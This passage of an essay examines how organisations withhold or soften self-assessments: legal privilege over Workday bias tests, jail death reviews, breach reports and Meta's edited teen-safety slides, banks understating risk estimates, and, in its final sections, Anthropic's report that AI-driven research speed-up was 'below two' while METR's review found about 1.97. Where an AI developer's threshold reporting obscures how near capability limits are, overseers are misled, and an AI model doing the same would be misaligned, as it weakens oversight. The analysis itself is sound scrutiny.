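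But it also means a company can take credit for a test without showing how the product did. The fact sheet, like the heater brochure, would read the same whatever the tests had found. It does show that the company thought bias was worth testing for, and many customers will probably take it as reassurance.

Workday has also told customers, in *Demystifying AI in Hiring*, that there is "no evidence" that its technology harms protected groups. Workday's *Responsible AI and Bias Mitigation for HiredScore Spotlight* summarizes an analysis of another tool by an outside firm, Secretariat, which found no evidence of disparate impact. Secretariat used six months of data on Workday's own job applicants in the New York area, and only for the five job profiles with the most applications. Workday discloses these limits and warns that results may differ elsewhere. Readers can examine this analysis but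 not the privileged tests, so they can't tell whether the two agree.

Workday may be keeping its test results secret for reasons unrelated to what the tests found. Companies routinely claim privilege over good results too, because disclosing one could oblige them to disclose bad results on the same subject. Privilege lets companies publish selectively, but claiming it is not evidence that the withheld results are worse.

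A company is more likely to lose privilege over an internal review if it relies on that review in court. In *Paknad*, a California case described by the law firm Proskauer, an employer defended itself against a harassment claim by citing the thoroughness of its lawyer's investigations. The court held that this defense put the adequacy of the investigations in dispute and waived privilege over the relevant parts. If Workday had cited a clean bias test in its defense at trial, it could well have had to produce the data. A company can avoid this outcome by not mentioning its tests in court, even if it praises them to customers.

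### A jail's reviews of its own deaths

*Greer* involved the same problem in a public body. Frankie Greer had a seizure in a San Diego jail, fell from his top bunk and suffered a brain injury. His lawyers asked for the sheriff's Critical Incident Review Board records. The board meets after deaths and serious injuries. Employees present the facts and leave, the board questions the department's experts, and then its members, including the department's chief lawyer, talk among themselves. A lieutenant writes the report.

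The trial judge read the reports and ordered the county to give them to Greer's lawyers. She later relied on similar findings in several of the reports to conclude that senior officials had known of many deaths caused by staff failing to meet serious medical needs. The county settled for $7.75 million, according to *9th Circuit blocks release of sheriff's internal jail-death reviews, denying Union-Tribune's request* (Davis, 2025). Three news organizations then asked the judge to make the reports public. She agreed, but the county appealed and won by two votes to one.

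The opinions in *Greer v. County of San Diego*, which FindLaw publishes together, differ mostly over what counts as legal advice. The trial court had found that the board's main purpose was to investigate and improve the jails, and that legal advice was incidental. The majority thought the two purposes couldn't be neatly separated, because a lawyer has to find out what happened before judging whether the county is liable, and because telling a client how to avoid the next lawsuit is also legal advice.

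Judge Lucy Koh dissented, pointing out that a driving instructor who explains how to avoid a ticket isn't giving legal advice. She found no assessment of the county's liability in any of the reports, and three of them recorded no statement by the lawyer. She would have blacked out any privileged passages and released the rest. Her argument is stronger on the contents of the reports, which the majority hardly discussed. But the board's written policy supported the majority, because it defined the board's purpose as consulting lawyers.

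The judges also disagreed about motive. The lawyer who designed the board had written in a magazine article that having a legal adviser present might keep its discussions "under the cloak of the attorney-client privilege". The trial judge thought this suggested that the adviser was there mainly to keep the discussions secret. The majority read "cloak" as a neutral word and held that the board should be judged by how it worked, not by what its designer thought. So a review may keep its privilege even if the person who set it up has written about keeping its discussions secret.

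Criticism of a review can strengthen the case for keeping it secret. The California State Auditor (2022) complained that the board seemed to focus on protecting the department from lawsuits rather than on the welfare of people in its jails. The majority cited this complaint as evidence that the board's primary purpose was legal. The Ninth Circuit refused to rehear the case in August 2025, and Davis reports that by then the county's lawyers were using the decision to withhold such reports in other lawsuits over jail deaths.

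### Reports with a business purpose

Courts have been less generous to companies that investigate data breaches. Capital One, an American bank, had a security firm on retainer before hackers stole its customers' data in 2019. After the breach, the bank's lawyers commissioned a report from the same firm, but the work hardly differed from what the firm had already agreed to do. The bank shared the report widely inside the company and with regulators, and Baker Donelson notes that the IT department paid for it. In 2020 a federal court in Virginia denied the report work-product protection because the bank would have wanted much the same report without any lawsuit. A year later a court in Washington ordered the law firm Clark Hill to produce a report on its own breach, even though the work had gone through outside lawyers. Clark Hill had shared the report widely and used it in running the business.

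These cases are hard to reconcile with *Greer*, since a jail also needs to know why people die there whether or not anyone sues. The outcomes differ partly because the legal tests differ, as the Capital One ruling concerned work product and *Greer* concerned attorney-client privilege. The documents also differed. Capital One had an earlier contract for the same work, while the sheriff's department had a policy that put legal advice first.

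Australian courts ask whether legal advice was a document's *dominant purpose*, which sounds much like the Ninth Circuit's test. After the health insurer Medibank had customer data stolen in 2022, it hired the consultants Deloitte through its lawyers to investigate. The contract described the dominant purpose as helping the lawyers. But eight days earlier Medibank had told the stock exchange that the review would help it learn from the event, and it had also invited the financial regulator to suggest what the review should cover. In the Federal Court of Australia's *McClure v Medibank Private Limited* (2025), Justice Rofe held that Deloitte's three reports weren't privileged. She accepted that the chairman and chief executive sincerely believed the purpose was legal, but decided the question on all the evidence. She didn't inspect the reports, because she expected their many references to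 privilege to prove little.

Medibank lost an appeal in March 2026 over whether it could keep three Deloitte reports secret. In the Federal Court of Australia's *Medibank Private Limited v McClure* (2026), Justice Lee explained that close involvement by lawyers doesn't settle whether a document is privileged. Medibank did keep several narrower documents secret, including some about negotiations with the hackers, according to Allens' *Mixed results in Medibank class action on privilege claims over investigation reports* (2025). The public may still not see the Deloitte reports. Medibank's notice *2022 cybercrime event* describes an order to give them, under a confidentiality agreement, to the customers suing the company.

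The Australian court used Medibank's public statements to help decide why the company had wanted the review. In the accounts of the Workday order, the fact sheet is relevant only to whether the company later gave up privilege. If a court treated advertising as evidence of a test's purpose, companies would find it harder to tell customers that the test was a safety measure and then tell a judge that it was part of getting legal advice.

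### A privilege for self-criticism

American courts have sometimes tried to protect honest reviews whether or not a lawyer took part. In *Bredice v. Doctors Hospital* (1970), the family of a dead patient sued a hospital in Washington and asked for the minutes of staff meetings about the patient's care. The judge refused, reasoning that doctors wouldn't criticize each other's work frankly if their words could end up in a malpractice trial, and that patients would suffer for it. Lawyers call this protection the *self-critical analysis privilege*, and companies soon claimed it for reviews of their hiring and product safety.

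The privilege for self-critical analysis has had little success outside medicine. In *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises* (1992), an injured seaman asked for the minutes of a ship's safety committee. The Ninth Circuit said that if the privilege existed at all, a company would have to show that the document came from a critical review of its own conduct, that the public has a strong interest in such reviews continuing, that disclosure would discourage them, and that the company expected the document to stay confidential and kept it so. The court found that disclosure would not discourage routine safety reviews, because companies have many other reasons to prevent accidents. Many judges also think that legislatures should create new privileges, and the Supreme Court refused in 1990 to create one for universities' reviews of their professors. Courts that do accept the privilege often protect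 only opinions and leave the facts open to discovery. Legislatures have protected some reviews by statute, most widely in medicine and, in some states, for environmental audits.

Legal privilege may give a committee's discussions a great deal of protection if it meets to assess the company's liability, but usually gives none if it meets only to prevent the next accident. A company that wants frank discussion therefore has a reason to focus its safety reviews more on lawsuits.

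### Whether secrecy leads to repairs

The best argument for privilege is that without it companies would investigate less and write less down. The San Diego jails offer some evidence. Besides the board's meetings, the sheriff's department had to carry out a medical review within 30 days of every death. The California State Auditor found no written findings on the person's care in 22 of 30 cases. The chief medical officer was reluctant to put the reviews in a formal report unless something prevented their use in lawsuits. Otherwise, he said, staff would avoid pointing out mistakes. He had an interest in saying so, and the auditor noted that other counties had policies for documenting the same reviews. But his fear is reasonable, and it matches the incentives in the earlier calculation.

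In that calculation, a company with a legal exposure of 45 wouldn't look for a defect even if the test were free. If privilege reduced the exposure to 20, the expected benefit of looking would be 0.1 × (50 − 10 − 20) = 2, which is more than the test's cost of 1, so the company would look.

The calculation assumed that the company repairs what it finds. Suppose a repair costs 60, while leaving the defect alone costs 50 in recalls and damages, plus 20 more if a jury learns that the company knew. Without privilege, doing nothing costs 70, so the company makes the repair. If privilege keeps the jury from learning what the company knew, doing nothing costs only 50, so the company leaves the defect in place. Privilege can therefore lead companies to find more defects but repair fewer. Which effect is larger depends on how often companies would fix a known defect anyway, and courts don't consider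 that when they decide whether a review is privileged.

The board's record in San Diego suggests that this omission matters. The auditor examined 18 cases that had gone to the board and found that only six led to substantive action, such as a change in policy or training. In another six, the board indicated that policy changes could be merited but recommended none. An assistant sheriff replied that the department sometimes made changes without waiting for the board, though the minutes didn't always record them. The board generally didn't review deaths from natural causes, partly because they carried little risk of a lawsuit. These were nearly half of all deaths in the jails, and the auditor found serious deficiencies in care before some of them.

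None of this shows that the board would have done better in public, since its members might have said less. The auditor accepted that the department needed a confidential place to discuss lawsuits, but objected that no separate public process showed what it had learned and changed. The sheriff has since begun publishing brief summaries of the board's meetings, but Davis found that by late August 2025 the sheriff had posted none for 2024.

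## What happens to a review when lawyers direct it

Some of the best evidence on how lawyers change a review comes from investigations of cyberattacks. Lawyers often direct these investigations, though few have the technical skill to find out how the intruders got in, which the victim badly needs to know. The security firm CrowdStrike reported that outside lawyers directed 49% of its investigations in 2020 (cited in Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023, *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*).

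Insurers first wanted a lawyer involved early because the first breaches that companies had to report mostly exposed customers' personal data, and lawsuits were often among the largest costs. The practice carried over to ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock up a company's files and demand payment, although victims of these attacks faced fewer lawsuits. Schwarcz and colleagues also mention a more cynical explanation, that stressing the need for secrecy keeps the lawyers in charge.

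### What investigators and lawyers describe

Schwarcz and colleagues drew on more than sixty interviews with lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers and regulators. *Lessons Lost* (Woods, Böhme and colleagues, 2023) reports 69 interviews and explains the method in more detail. The studies share three authors and probably many interviews, so they are best treated as one body of evidence.

The researchers began by asking how insurance affects investigations. After 29 interviews, mostly with investigators and insurers, they still couldn't explain why lawyers were so central. They interviewed another 40 people, 23 of them lawyers, about what lawyers advise and why. The video interviews lasted 30 to 60 minutes, with different questions for each profession. They found participants through referrals, an advertisement and unsolicited emails, some of them to large law firms outside the insurance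 business. They listed the steps people described for keeping findings confidential, then checked the transcripts to see who supported, contradicted or qualified each one.

Many of these steps are understandable responses to rulings like the one against Capital One, whose investigators were already on retainer. According to Schwarcz and colleagues, lawyers now insist on hiring security firms that know little about the client's networks. These firms have to learn in the middle of an attack what a firm that had worked with the company for years would already know, such as which server runs the payroll and which strange-looking traffic is normal.

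Lawyers also restrict direct contact between the investigators and the client, so technical details have to pass through someone who may not understand them. One investigator recalled a case in which the company's lawyer specialized in real estate, knew nothing about payment card security standards, and "was there to protect the brand". The same investigator said that talking to the company's IT staff let investigators understand what had happened and pick up minor details.

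Lawyers also commonly tell investigators to leave out recommendations. Advice on improving security looks like ordinary business advice, which weakens the claim to privilege, and a list of missing precautions would help anyone suing the company. But the investigators have just traced the intruders' route and may know better than anyone how to close it. Without their advice, the company's staff have to work out the repairs themselves, often without seeing the findings, because lawyers also strictly limit which employees receive them.

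Increasingly, lawyers ask for no final report. Woods and colleagues found that most of the lawyers discouraged investigators from producing formal reports or putting repairs in writing. A spoken briefing may be enough for the people in the room, but it doesn't help a head of security who joins two years later, and directors who want to know whether the company made the repairs have no written list to check. When investigators do write a report, some lawyers suggest changes that obscure the cause of the breach or what could have prevented it. Such a report may be worse than none, because a later reader could conclude that nobody found the cause.

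Other companies lose information too, because lawyers routinely refuse to give insurers, regulators or the police anything in writing about a breach. An insurer could compare hundreds of written reports to see which precautions had worked, but spoken summaries are much harder to compare.

Investigators have good reason to do what the lawyers want. An insured victim usually calls a hotline, typically run by a law firm, which recommends investigators from the insurer's approved list. One law firm, Mullen Coughlin, was itself on 20 insurers' lists in 2022. Investigators who displease the insurers and lawyers seldom lose their current job but may not be hired again. One participant said that forensic firms share spreadsheets on how particular law firms, and even individual lawyers, want investigations presented.

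### How far to trust the interviews

The interviews show what people in the industry say lawyers advise, but not whether companies that skipped the final report suffered more attacks afterwards. The participants weren't a random sample, so what most of them reported may not be true of most breach lawyers, though the researchers reached 70% of the law firms that appeared on more than two insurers' lists. Investigators may also resent the lawyers who supervise them and the insurers who typically pay them 30% below market rates, which could bias their accounts.

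The best reason to trust the findings is that lawyers described these practices themselves, and they had little to gain from admitting that they discourage written reports. The researchers also presented 12 claims from the first stage at an online workshop so that people in the industry could correct them. Viewers contradicted one, that companies often replace their investigators halfway through, and the researchers dropped it. Lawyers indicated that they wouldn't attend such an event, so for the second stage the researchers had to settle for emailed comments on a written summary.

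Lawyers can't be the only reason companies fail to learn from attacks. The US government's guide to handling security incidents describes learning and improving as one of the steps companies most often skip, and some earlier studies found that companies didn't always identify the cause. Some participants thought the system of lawyers and approved firms helped victims, because everyone had agreed on prices and contracts before the crisis. Still, a company that was already unlikely to write down what it had learned is even less likely to do so when its lawyer advises against it. Schwarcz and colleagues propose protecting such findings whether or not a lawyer took part, and requiring victims to disclose certain evidence in return.

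### Four documents at Meta

Lawyers get involved in a cyberattack after it happens, but at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, they advised on research that was still under way. Courts have spent more than a year dealing with a dispute over four documents in which Meta researchers pass on or discuss this advice. The documents date from 12 November 2022 to 7 July 2023, when Meta was already facing a large group of federal lawsuits over social media's effects on young people.

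The District of Columbia brought its own consumer protection case in October 2023. Meta gave it the four documents along with many others. When the District's lawyers pointed out that the four might contain legal advice, Meta took them back and claimed privilege. Judge Yvonne Williams of the Superior Court of the District of Columbia read them in private and described them in the *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege*, dated 23 October 2025.

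In the first two documents, researchers relay lawyers' advice to remove parts of a study that showed Meta knew about teenagers' developmental vulnerability, because government investigators could use them. The third concerns lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on harm to teenagers' mental health. The last is about a presentation for executives on how much harmful content teenagers were seeing. Judge Williams picked out the words "remove," "block," "limit," "update" and "button[] up." The researchers may have shortened or misunderstood the lawyers' advice when they reported it, though Meta didn't dispute the accuracy of the messages.

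The District first argued that Meta had given up its privilege through its public statements. In a 2021 interview, Meta's president of global affairs had denied that the company commissions research and then hides it. Judge Williams rejected this argument for much the same reason that Workday kept its privilege despite its fact sheet. The interview revealed no legal advice, and Meta hadn't used it to gain an advantage in court.

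But she accepted the District's argument that the crime-fraud exception applied. Privilege lets lawyers talk their clients out of wrongdoing, and that justification disappears when a client uses a lawyer's advice to do wrong. In the District of Columbia, the party seeking the documents must show probable cause to believe that the client consulted a lawyer for help with a crime or fraud and that the advice was misused. Probable cause means that a reasonable and prudent person would have grounds to believe it, which is far less than proof. The exception there also covers other misconduct fundamentally at odds with a fair trial. Judge Williams found probable cause that Meta had sought and followed advice to "obfuscate its potential liability" in the federal lawsuits. She added in a footnote that she wasn't deciding whether Meta had in fact done so.

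Meta called the exchanges "routine, appropriate lawyer-client discussions" and said no research findings had been deleted or destroyed, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Loses Bid to Block Internal Docs on Teen Mental Health* (2025). Judge Williams refused to reconsider in January 2026. *Meta Can't Revisit Order Blocking Clawback Of Attorney Docs* (Curley, 2026) reports that she said Meta couldn't use "sleight of hand" to recharacterize the messages.

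### Why two California courts disagreed

A week later, Magistrate Judge Peter Kang, who handled disputes over evidence in the federal lawsuits, came to the opposite conclusion about the same four documents. His order of 12 January 2026 depended on whether anyone had destroyed evidence or changed it beyond recovery. He agreed that a lawyer's advice to destroy evidence could lose its protection, but he didn't find that this had happened. *An Attorney-Client Communication Advising Spoliation is Not Privileged* (Berman, 2026) quotes the order at length.

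The first two documents concerned the proposal for a study called MYST. One researcher had written that the disputed language "ultimately" stayed as it was. Meta had already handed over seven versions of the study and still had copies of the proposal from before the lawyers gave their advice. The disputed messages in the third document contained nothing about altering or destroying evidence, although the record indicated that the lawyers had discussed redesigning the study. In the fourth case, the slides changed after lawyers suggested edits, but the earlier versions survived.

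Judge Kang ordered Meta to produce the earlier versions so that the plaintiffs could see every change. He let the plaintiffs try again if the versions did not exist. In May 2026 he rejected another attempt to use the exception and ordered Meta to produce the original slide deck, according to the Daily Journal's *Judge rejects bid to pierce Meta privilege claims in social media MDL* (2026).

On 15 January a state court in Los Angeles also refused to apply the exception. It held that privilege covers a lawyer's advice on how to direct and characterize future research and whether to publish it, as long as nobody destroys evidence or conceals it in a lawsuit. Plaintiffs may tell a jury what the research found, how it changed and that the company never published it, but they may not use the lawyers' messages to explain why.

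The judges were applying different law, as Judge Kang pointed out. He also had sworn statements from the employees, which Judge Williams had declined to consider. But the judges differed mainly over what counted as misconduct. Judge Williams thought changing research to make a case harder to prove could be misconduct, while the California judges looked at whether the plaintiffs had lost access to evidence.

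Meta filed a petition for *mandamus*, a special request for the District of Columbia Court of Appeals to intervene before the case ended. The court refused on 16 July 2026. According to MLex's *DC Court of Appeals denies Meta petition to keep documents confidential* (2026), it would have intervened only if the record had "clearly and indisputably foreclosed" the conclusion that Meta used its lawyers' advice to further a fraud. That standard is very hard to meet, so the refusal left Judge Williams' order in place without settling whether it was right.

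### What the lawyers changed

In August 2026 the federal claims of 29 states went to trial in Oakland before Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers. She took a different approach from Judges Williams and Kang by asking whether the lawyers had been giving legal advice at all. She said a lawyer's comments on ongoing research are business advice, which privilege doesn't protect even when it concerns risk. But she found one document to be entirely legal opinion and let Meta keep it secret, as the Daily Journal's *Meta judge draws line between legal, business advice in privilege fight* (2026) reports.

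On 25 August she overruled Judge Kang's decisions on a chat dated 7 July 2023 and let the states see all of it. Its date and subject match those of the fourth document in the District of Columbia case. According to MLex (2026), Instagram's teen well-being team was preparing slides for Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, and Max Eulenstein, its head of product, when one lawyer began editing them. At least five other lawyers soon joined in. "Shoot, she's tearing apart some of our strongest slides," a team member wrote in the chat.

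The lawyers removed figures showing that teenagers saw content about bullying, suicide, hate and nudity at 1.5 times the rate for adults, and content about eating disorders at 2.5 times the rate. They also changed a statement that teenagers and parents were "worried about social media" to say they "care deeply" about it. Francesco Fogu, a director of product design, wrote that the changes "could change the outcome of the discussions".

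The chat also contains some evidence of motive. One team member guessed that the lawyers didn't want "a paper trail" linking the information to leaders who might have to testify. She later pasted in an instruction from an in-house lawyer that, for Eulenstein or anyone more senior, the team should get the deck "buttoned up so there's no litigation exposure risk". Protecting executives from having to testify about what they knew is a different aim from making sure the slides were accurate. The lawyer may also have doubted the figures, but the short instruction contains no mention of this.

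Fogu gave a milder account in court. He said that "worried" and "care deeply" meant the same thing, and that if the team removed something from the beginning of the deck, it made sure to include it later. The Jerusalem Post (2026) reports that he first acknowledged that the 1.5 figure had been removed from one slide, then told Meta's lawyer that it appeared on another. He also testified that the meeting helped the team win approval for Teen Accounts, a set of protections that Instagram launched in 2024. If so, the research led to action despite the edits, though nobody can know whether the original slides would have led to more action or faster action.

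Mosseri testified that he had not known about the chat and had never encouraged people to bring him less information. He said it "makes sense" that the people preparing the document would want it to be accurate (Michigan Public, 2026). Even if he didn't know about the chat, the edits could still have done harm, because an executive who doesn't know that someone has removed a figure has no reason to ask for it.

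The trial ended the next day, when the judge approved a settlement worth up to $17.1 billion. She also raised concerns about Meta's handling of privilege, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*. Personal injury plaintiffs then asked for a special master, an outside expert to check Meta's privilege claims. In late September the judge ordered Meta to review its claims on 300 documents again, after hearing about Instagram hats embroidered with "a/c priv", lawyers' shorthand for attorney-client privilege (Law360, *Meta Celebrates 'Abuse' Of Atty-Client Privilege, Judge Told*). The hats are a joke and prove little, but they suggest that the label had become a familiar part of working there.

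### The case for letting lawyers edit

Business groups saw Judge Williams' order as a threat to ordinary legal work. The US Chamber of Commerce, the largest American business federation, and NetChoice, a trade association of online businesses, supported Meta's petition in their *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026). They argue that almost any good legal advice makes a company harder to sue. If that counts as obfuscation, a company could lose its privilege just because its lawyer did a competent job.

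They also point out that company lawyers routinely review drafts for loose wording. An employee may present a private guess as the company's conclusion, or write "this is negligence" in notes without knowing the term's legal meaning. An opponent can later read such a sentence to a jury as if it were a confession. The brief cites a 2023 guide for company lawyers, *Ten Steps to Avoid Creating the Internal Document from Hell*, which recommends that authors who go beyond what they know say clearly that they are giving an opinion, as most scientists would also advise.

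Judge Williams had described the messages as "direct evidence that Meta engaged in a consumer fraud" when refusing to reconsider. The Chamber and NetChoice object that a message can be relevant to a fraud claim without having helped anyone commit fraud. If relevance were enough, a plaintiff could obtain a company's legal advice just by accusing it of fraud. They also warn that employees who no longer trust the privilege may censor themselves more heavily than a lawyer would have advised. This is plausible, since someone who isn't sure which sentences are legally risky may avoid the whole subject.

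These arguments are strong criticism of the order's reasoning but a less convincing defence of what happened to the research. Most of the brief's examples concern opinions and careless words, and a measured rate of 1.5 is neither. One of the legal manuals the brief quotes also goes well beyond advice about wording, advising lawyers to tell managers and employees to "stop writing memos or correspondence regarding the dispute". In a dispute over whether a product harms teenagers, that could easily include the company's safety research.

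### Correcting a document and steering the research

Suppose the heater engineer writes, "Old heaters are death traps. Four of the 40 I tested stayed on." If the company's lawyer deletes the first sentence, the report becomes more accurate, because the engineer tested switches and has no data on deaths. If the lawyer deletes the second, the report loses a true and important result. If the lawyer tells the engineer to test only new heaters from now on, the company will never learn how many other old ones stay on.

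All three instructions reduce the company's legal risk, so that motive can't distinguish a correction from interference. A more useful test is whether the lawyer would have made the same change to a flattering result. A lawyer who objected to the 1.5 figure because the sample was weak should have objected just as much to a figure of 0.5 from the same sample. It also matters whether the people who can fix the problem still get the information. By this standard, moving a figure to a later slide is a small change, while removing it from everything the executives see is a large one.

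Changing "worried" to "care deeply" fails the first test, unless the team had no evidence of worry. A parent who is worried about social media and one who is enthusiastic about it might both care deeply. The new wording is probably true, but an executive reading it would no longer learn that anything is wrong.

The MYST study is harder to judge. The wording that the lawyers objected to apparently stayed in the proposal, so that advice had no lasting effect. The redesign matters more, and Judge Kang's solution works less well for it. Comparing drafts recovers whatever the lawyers removed from a slide, but for a study plan it shows only which questions were dropped, not how teenagers would have answered them. A company can therefore keep every draft and still end up knowing less about its product.

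Jason Sattizahn, who worked as a researcher at Meta from 2018 to 2024, alleges that this happened to his work on virtual reality headsets. In one of his studies, 47% of women and 23% of men reported that harm they experienced in virtual reality had caused them anxiety or stress. In *Written Statement of Jason Sattizahn* (2025), which he gave to a US Senate subcommittee, he says that Meta then removed the questions about psychological and emotional harm from his research, and that it considered the data too "risky" to know. If that was the reason, Meta was acting on the incentive not to look that the earlier calculation showed.

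He also says that researchers on sensitive subjects needed a lawyer's approval at every stage, that the company softened or erased findings, and that it told him to delete evidence of sexual demands on children in Germany. The last allegation is far more serious than anything in the four documents, since deleted evidence can't be recovered by comparing drafts. These are the claims of one former employee who openly wants Congress to act against the company. Mosseri's testimony supports a small part of them. He said that after a leak in 2021, Instagram moved sensitive research on teenagers to a single team and let fewer people see it. Preventing another leak is a believable reason, but the restriction also keeps findings from engineers who might have used them.

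Judge Gonzalez Rogers was wary of generalizing from Sattizahn's experience. She noted that he hadn't been a senior employee and doubted that research on headsets was relevant to a case about social media. According to MLex (2026), she told the states they would have to prove individual instances of interference, and that trying to "impugn the entire process" was inappropriate. But she concluded that a Meta lawyer had wrongly claimed privilege over one exchange with a researcher, and said the lawyer should take an ethics course.

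Lawyers can have good reasons to redirect a study. Research on children raises questions about consent and privacy, and a badly worded survey can produce alarming but meaningless numbers. A dated note explaining why a question was dropped would help distinguish these reasons from fear of what the answer would be. But the note may be privileged if a lawyer gave the reason. Under the Los Angeles ruling, a jury could learn that the question was dropped without learning why, and a company with an innocent explanation might have to waive some of its privilege to offer it.

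## How findings are softened when they would trigger an obligation

The heater engineer measured a failure rate of 10%, which was over the company's limit of 5% and would have meant an expensive redesign. The company could lower the measured rate by counting three of the failures as misuse. It could keep the number and change the wording, for instance by writing that failures "remain uncommon". Or it could raise the limit to 12%.

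Any company that assesses itself has the same options when the result decides what it must do next. Banks offer the best evidence of how often companies use these options, because banks make thousands of these assessments and their borrowers' later defaults show how accurate they were.

### Banks that estimate their own risk

A bank must fund part of every loan with its shareholders' money, called *capital*, so that shareholders take the first losses. Capital is expensive, so most banks would like to hold less of it. Under the traditional approach, regulators set the amount by broad category. A €100 loan to a company without an outside credit rating usually requires €8 of capital. Basel II, an international agreement that Germany put into force in 2007, let banks use their own models instead. The bank estimates the probability that a borrower will default within a year, and a formula converts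 the estimate into a capital requirement.

Under the formula's standard assumptions for a large company, a bank needs about €9.20 of capital for every €100 lent if it estimates a 2% probability of default, and about €7.40 if it estimates 1%. Halving the estimate therefore reduces the required capital by about a fifth. The outcome of a single loan can't show that the lower estimate is wrong, because most borrowers repay at either level of risk.

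Records of many loans together can show whether banks' default estimates are too low. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2015) used German loan records from the years when banks were switching to the new, model-based approach. Banks switched at different times, so the researchers could compare loans under the two approaches during the same period. The banks' default estimates were too low by 0.5 to 1 percentage points, so a bank that expected 10 defaults among 1,000 borrowers would have 15 to 20. Loans made under the new approach also defaulted more often and lost more money than the others, although the banks held less capital against them.

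The error doesn't seem to be an innocent result of the financial crisis, which began soon after the switch, even though a model built on data from good years will predict too few defaults in bad ones. *Risk weights, lending, and financial stability*, a related study of German lending, found no such error in the default estimates for loans under the traditional approach, whose borrowers faced the same recession. The main difference was that these estimates didn't determine how much capital the bank had to hold.

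Behn and colleagues also found that banks charged higher interest rates on loans made under the new approach. A bank that believed its own low risk estimates would have had little reason to do so, which suggests that the people setting the rates knew the loans were riskier than the banks had told the regulator.

This isn't proof that anybody altered an estimate. Banks had some choice over which loans to move first, so the two groups of loans may have differed in ways the data don't show. A bank's estimates can also be too low on average, allowing it to hold less capital, even when its staff believe every number they report. This can happen if they lend most to companies whose risk the bank's model happens to underestimate.

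Behn and colleagues conclude that simpler and more transparent rules would protect the financial system better. A fixed charge of €8 removes a bank's reason to understate its risk estimate. But it also gives the bank a reason to pick the riskiest borrowers in each category, which is one of the problems models were meant to solve, since those borrowers pay the highest interest and require no extra capital.

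### Different estimates for the same borrower

The German evidence leaves open whether the two groups of loans were comparable. *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2018) avoids this problem by using American data on syndicates, the groups of banks from which large companies often borrow. Each bank in a syndicate makes its own estimate of the same borrower's risk, and the paper compares these estimates. Differences between them can't come from differences between borrowers.

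They found that banks with less capital reported lower risk, even after allowing for each bank's usual level of optimism. The pattern therefore can't be explained by some banks having consistently more optimistic models than others. Optimism spread randomly among banks would tend to produce the opposite pattern, because a lower risk estimate makes a bank appear to have more capital.

The effect was stronger for loans that were large, risky or opaque. A low risk estimate saves the most capital on a large loan, and is hard to challenge when the borrower is opaque. In an earlier version of the paper, *Banks' incentives and the quality of internal risk models*, Plosser and Santos put the difference across a bank's whole portfolio at up to one percentage point, the same as the gap between 2% and 1% in the calculation above.

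A bank short of capital might also have cut its risk department and so produced worse estimates. This has some support, because the estimates of banks with little capital explained the interest rates on their loans less well. But careless estimates should be too high about as often as too low, and these banks' estimates were lower. A shared bad procedure could explain the lopsided results of the 20 heater makers discussed earlier. The banks' results are much harder to explain that way, because the lopsidedness grew with what a bank stood to gain.

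Even so, many of the people involved may be acting more or less honestly. Estimating a default probability involves many defensible choices, such as how many years of data to use. A bank under pressure may look harder for reasons to prefer the choices that lower the estimate, and stop looking once it is low enough.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

AI developers also assess themselves against thresholds, but nothing like a loan default later reveals who was right. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that speeds up AI research, which could make models more dangerous faster than anyone can prepare for. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarizes the version in force since July. Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects two things:

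- Its models' overall capabilities are improving twice as fast as their fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research.
- The increase is plausibly due to AI doing research, and not to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

Anthropic put the speed-up below two in the public version of its August 2026 risk report but was less certain in the private version. According to Brinsa, METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private report implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

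The public statement is accurate if the speed-up was 1.97, but it would be equally accurate at 1.2, which would call for much less concern. The company had reduced an estimate to a yes-or-no answer at the point where that answer was least certain.

A rough calculation shows how uncertain "not yet" was. Suppose the true speed-up follows a bell curve centred on 1.97 with a standard deviation of 0.3, which is close to the uncertainty METR later reported for a similar measure. There is then a 46% chance that the speed-up exceeds two. Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, but even with the centre at 1.8, the chance is 25%. "Not yet" was probably the company's best guess, but a reader could easily have taken it for a finding.

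The public report did contain a warning. SiliconANGLE quotes Anthropic as writing that "we are less confident in this assessment" than before. But readers did not know how close the company thought it was to the threshold.

METR concluded that the models in use on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe and that they had plausibly crossed the early warning threshold. Both conclusions can be true, because an early warning is useful only if it comes while the risk is still low. Anthropic could therefore have written "we may have crossed it" without abandoning its conclusion about the risk.

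Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees the company's safety framework, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI speeds up the research, Brinsa reports. He acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive. Anthropic deserves some credit for not trying to hide the gap between the two versions of the report. It gave METR the private one and apparently let the comparison become public, although it had the right to redact METR's review.

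### Which speed-up to measure

Anthropic also had unusual freedom to choose what to measure. For a separate assessment of the company's progress up to October, METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one scale. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main results, and Brinsa describes an informal poll of Anthropic's staff.

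| Measure | Estimated speed-up |
|---|---|
| Growth in the index since October 2025, for Anthropic's models | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same, under other reasonable ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| The same, with other developers' models included | 1.4 |
| How much faster staff felt they worked, in Slack polls | about 12 |

Several of the numbers here are below two and several are above it, so someone could pick one to suit the conclusion they wanted. The comparison period also matters, because Anthropic's progress before late 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later increase look larger than it was.

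Leaving out unreleased models lowers the estimated speed-up in progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that a recent Anthropic system card had put the estimate at about 1.7, and that adding newer internal models raised it to about 1.9. He adds that someone who looked only at released models could argue that progress had jumped once and then continued at its old pace. An outsider working only from published information would therefore tend to understate the speed-up, even if everyone was honest.

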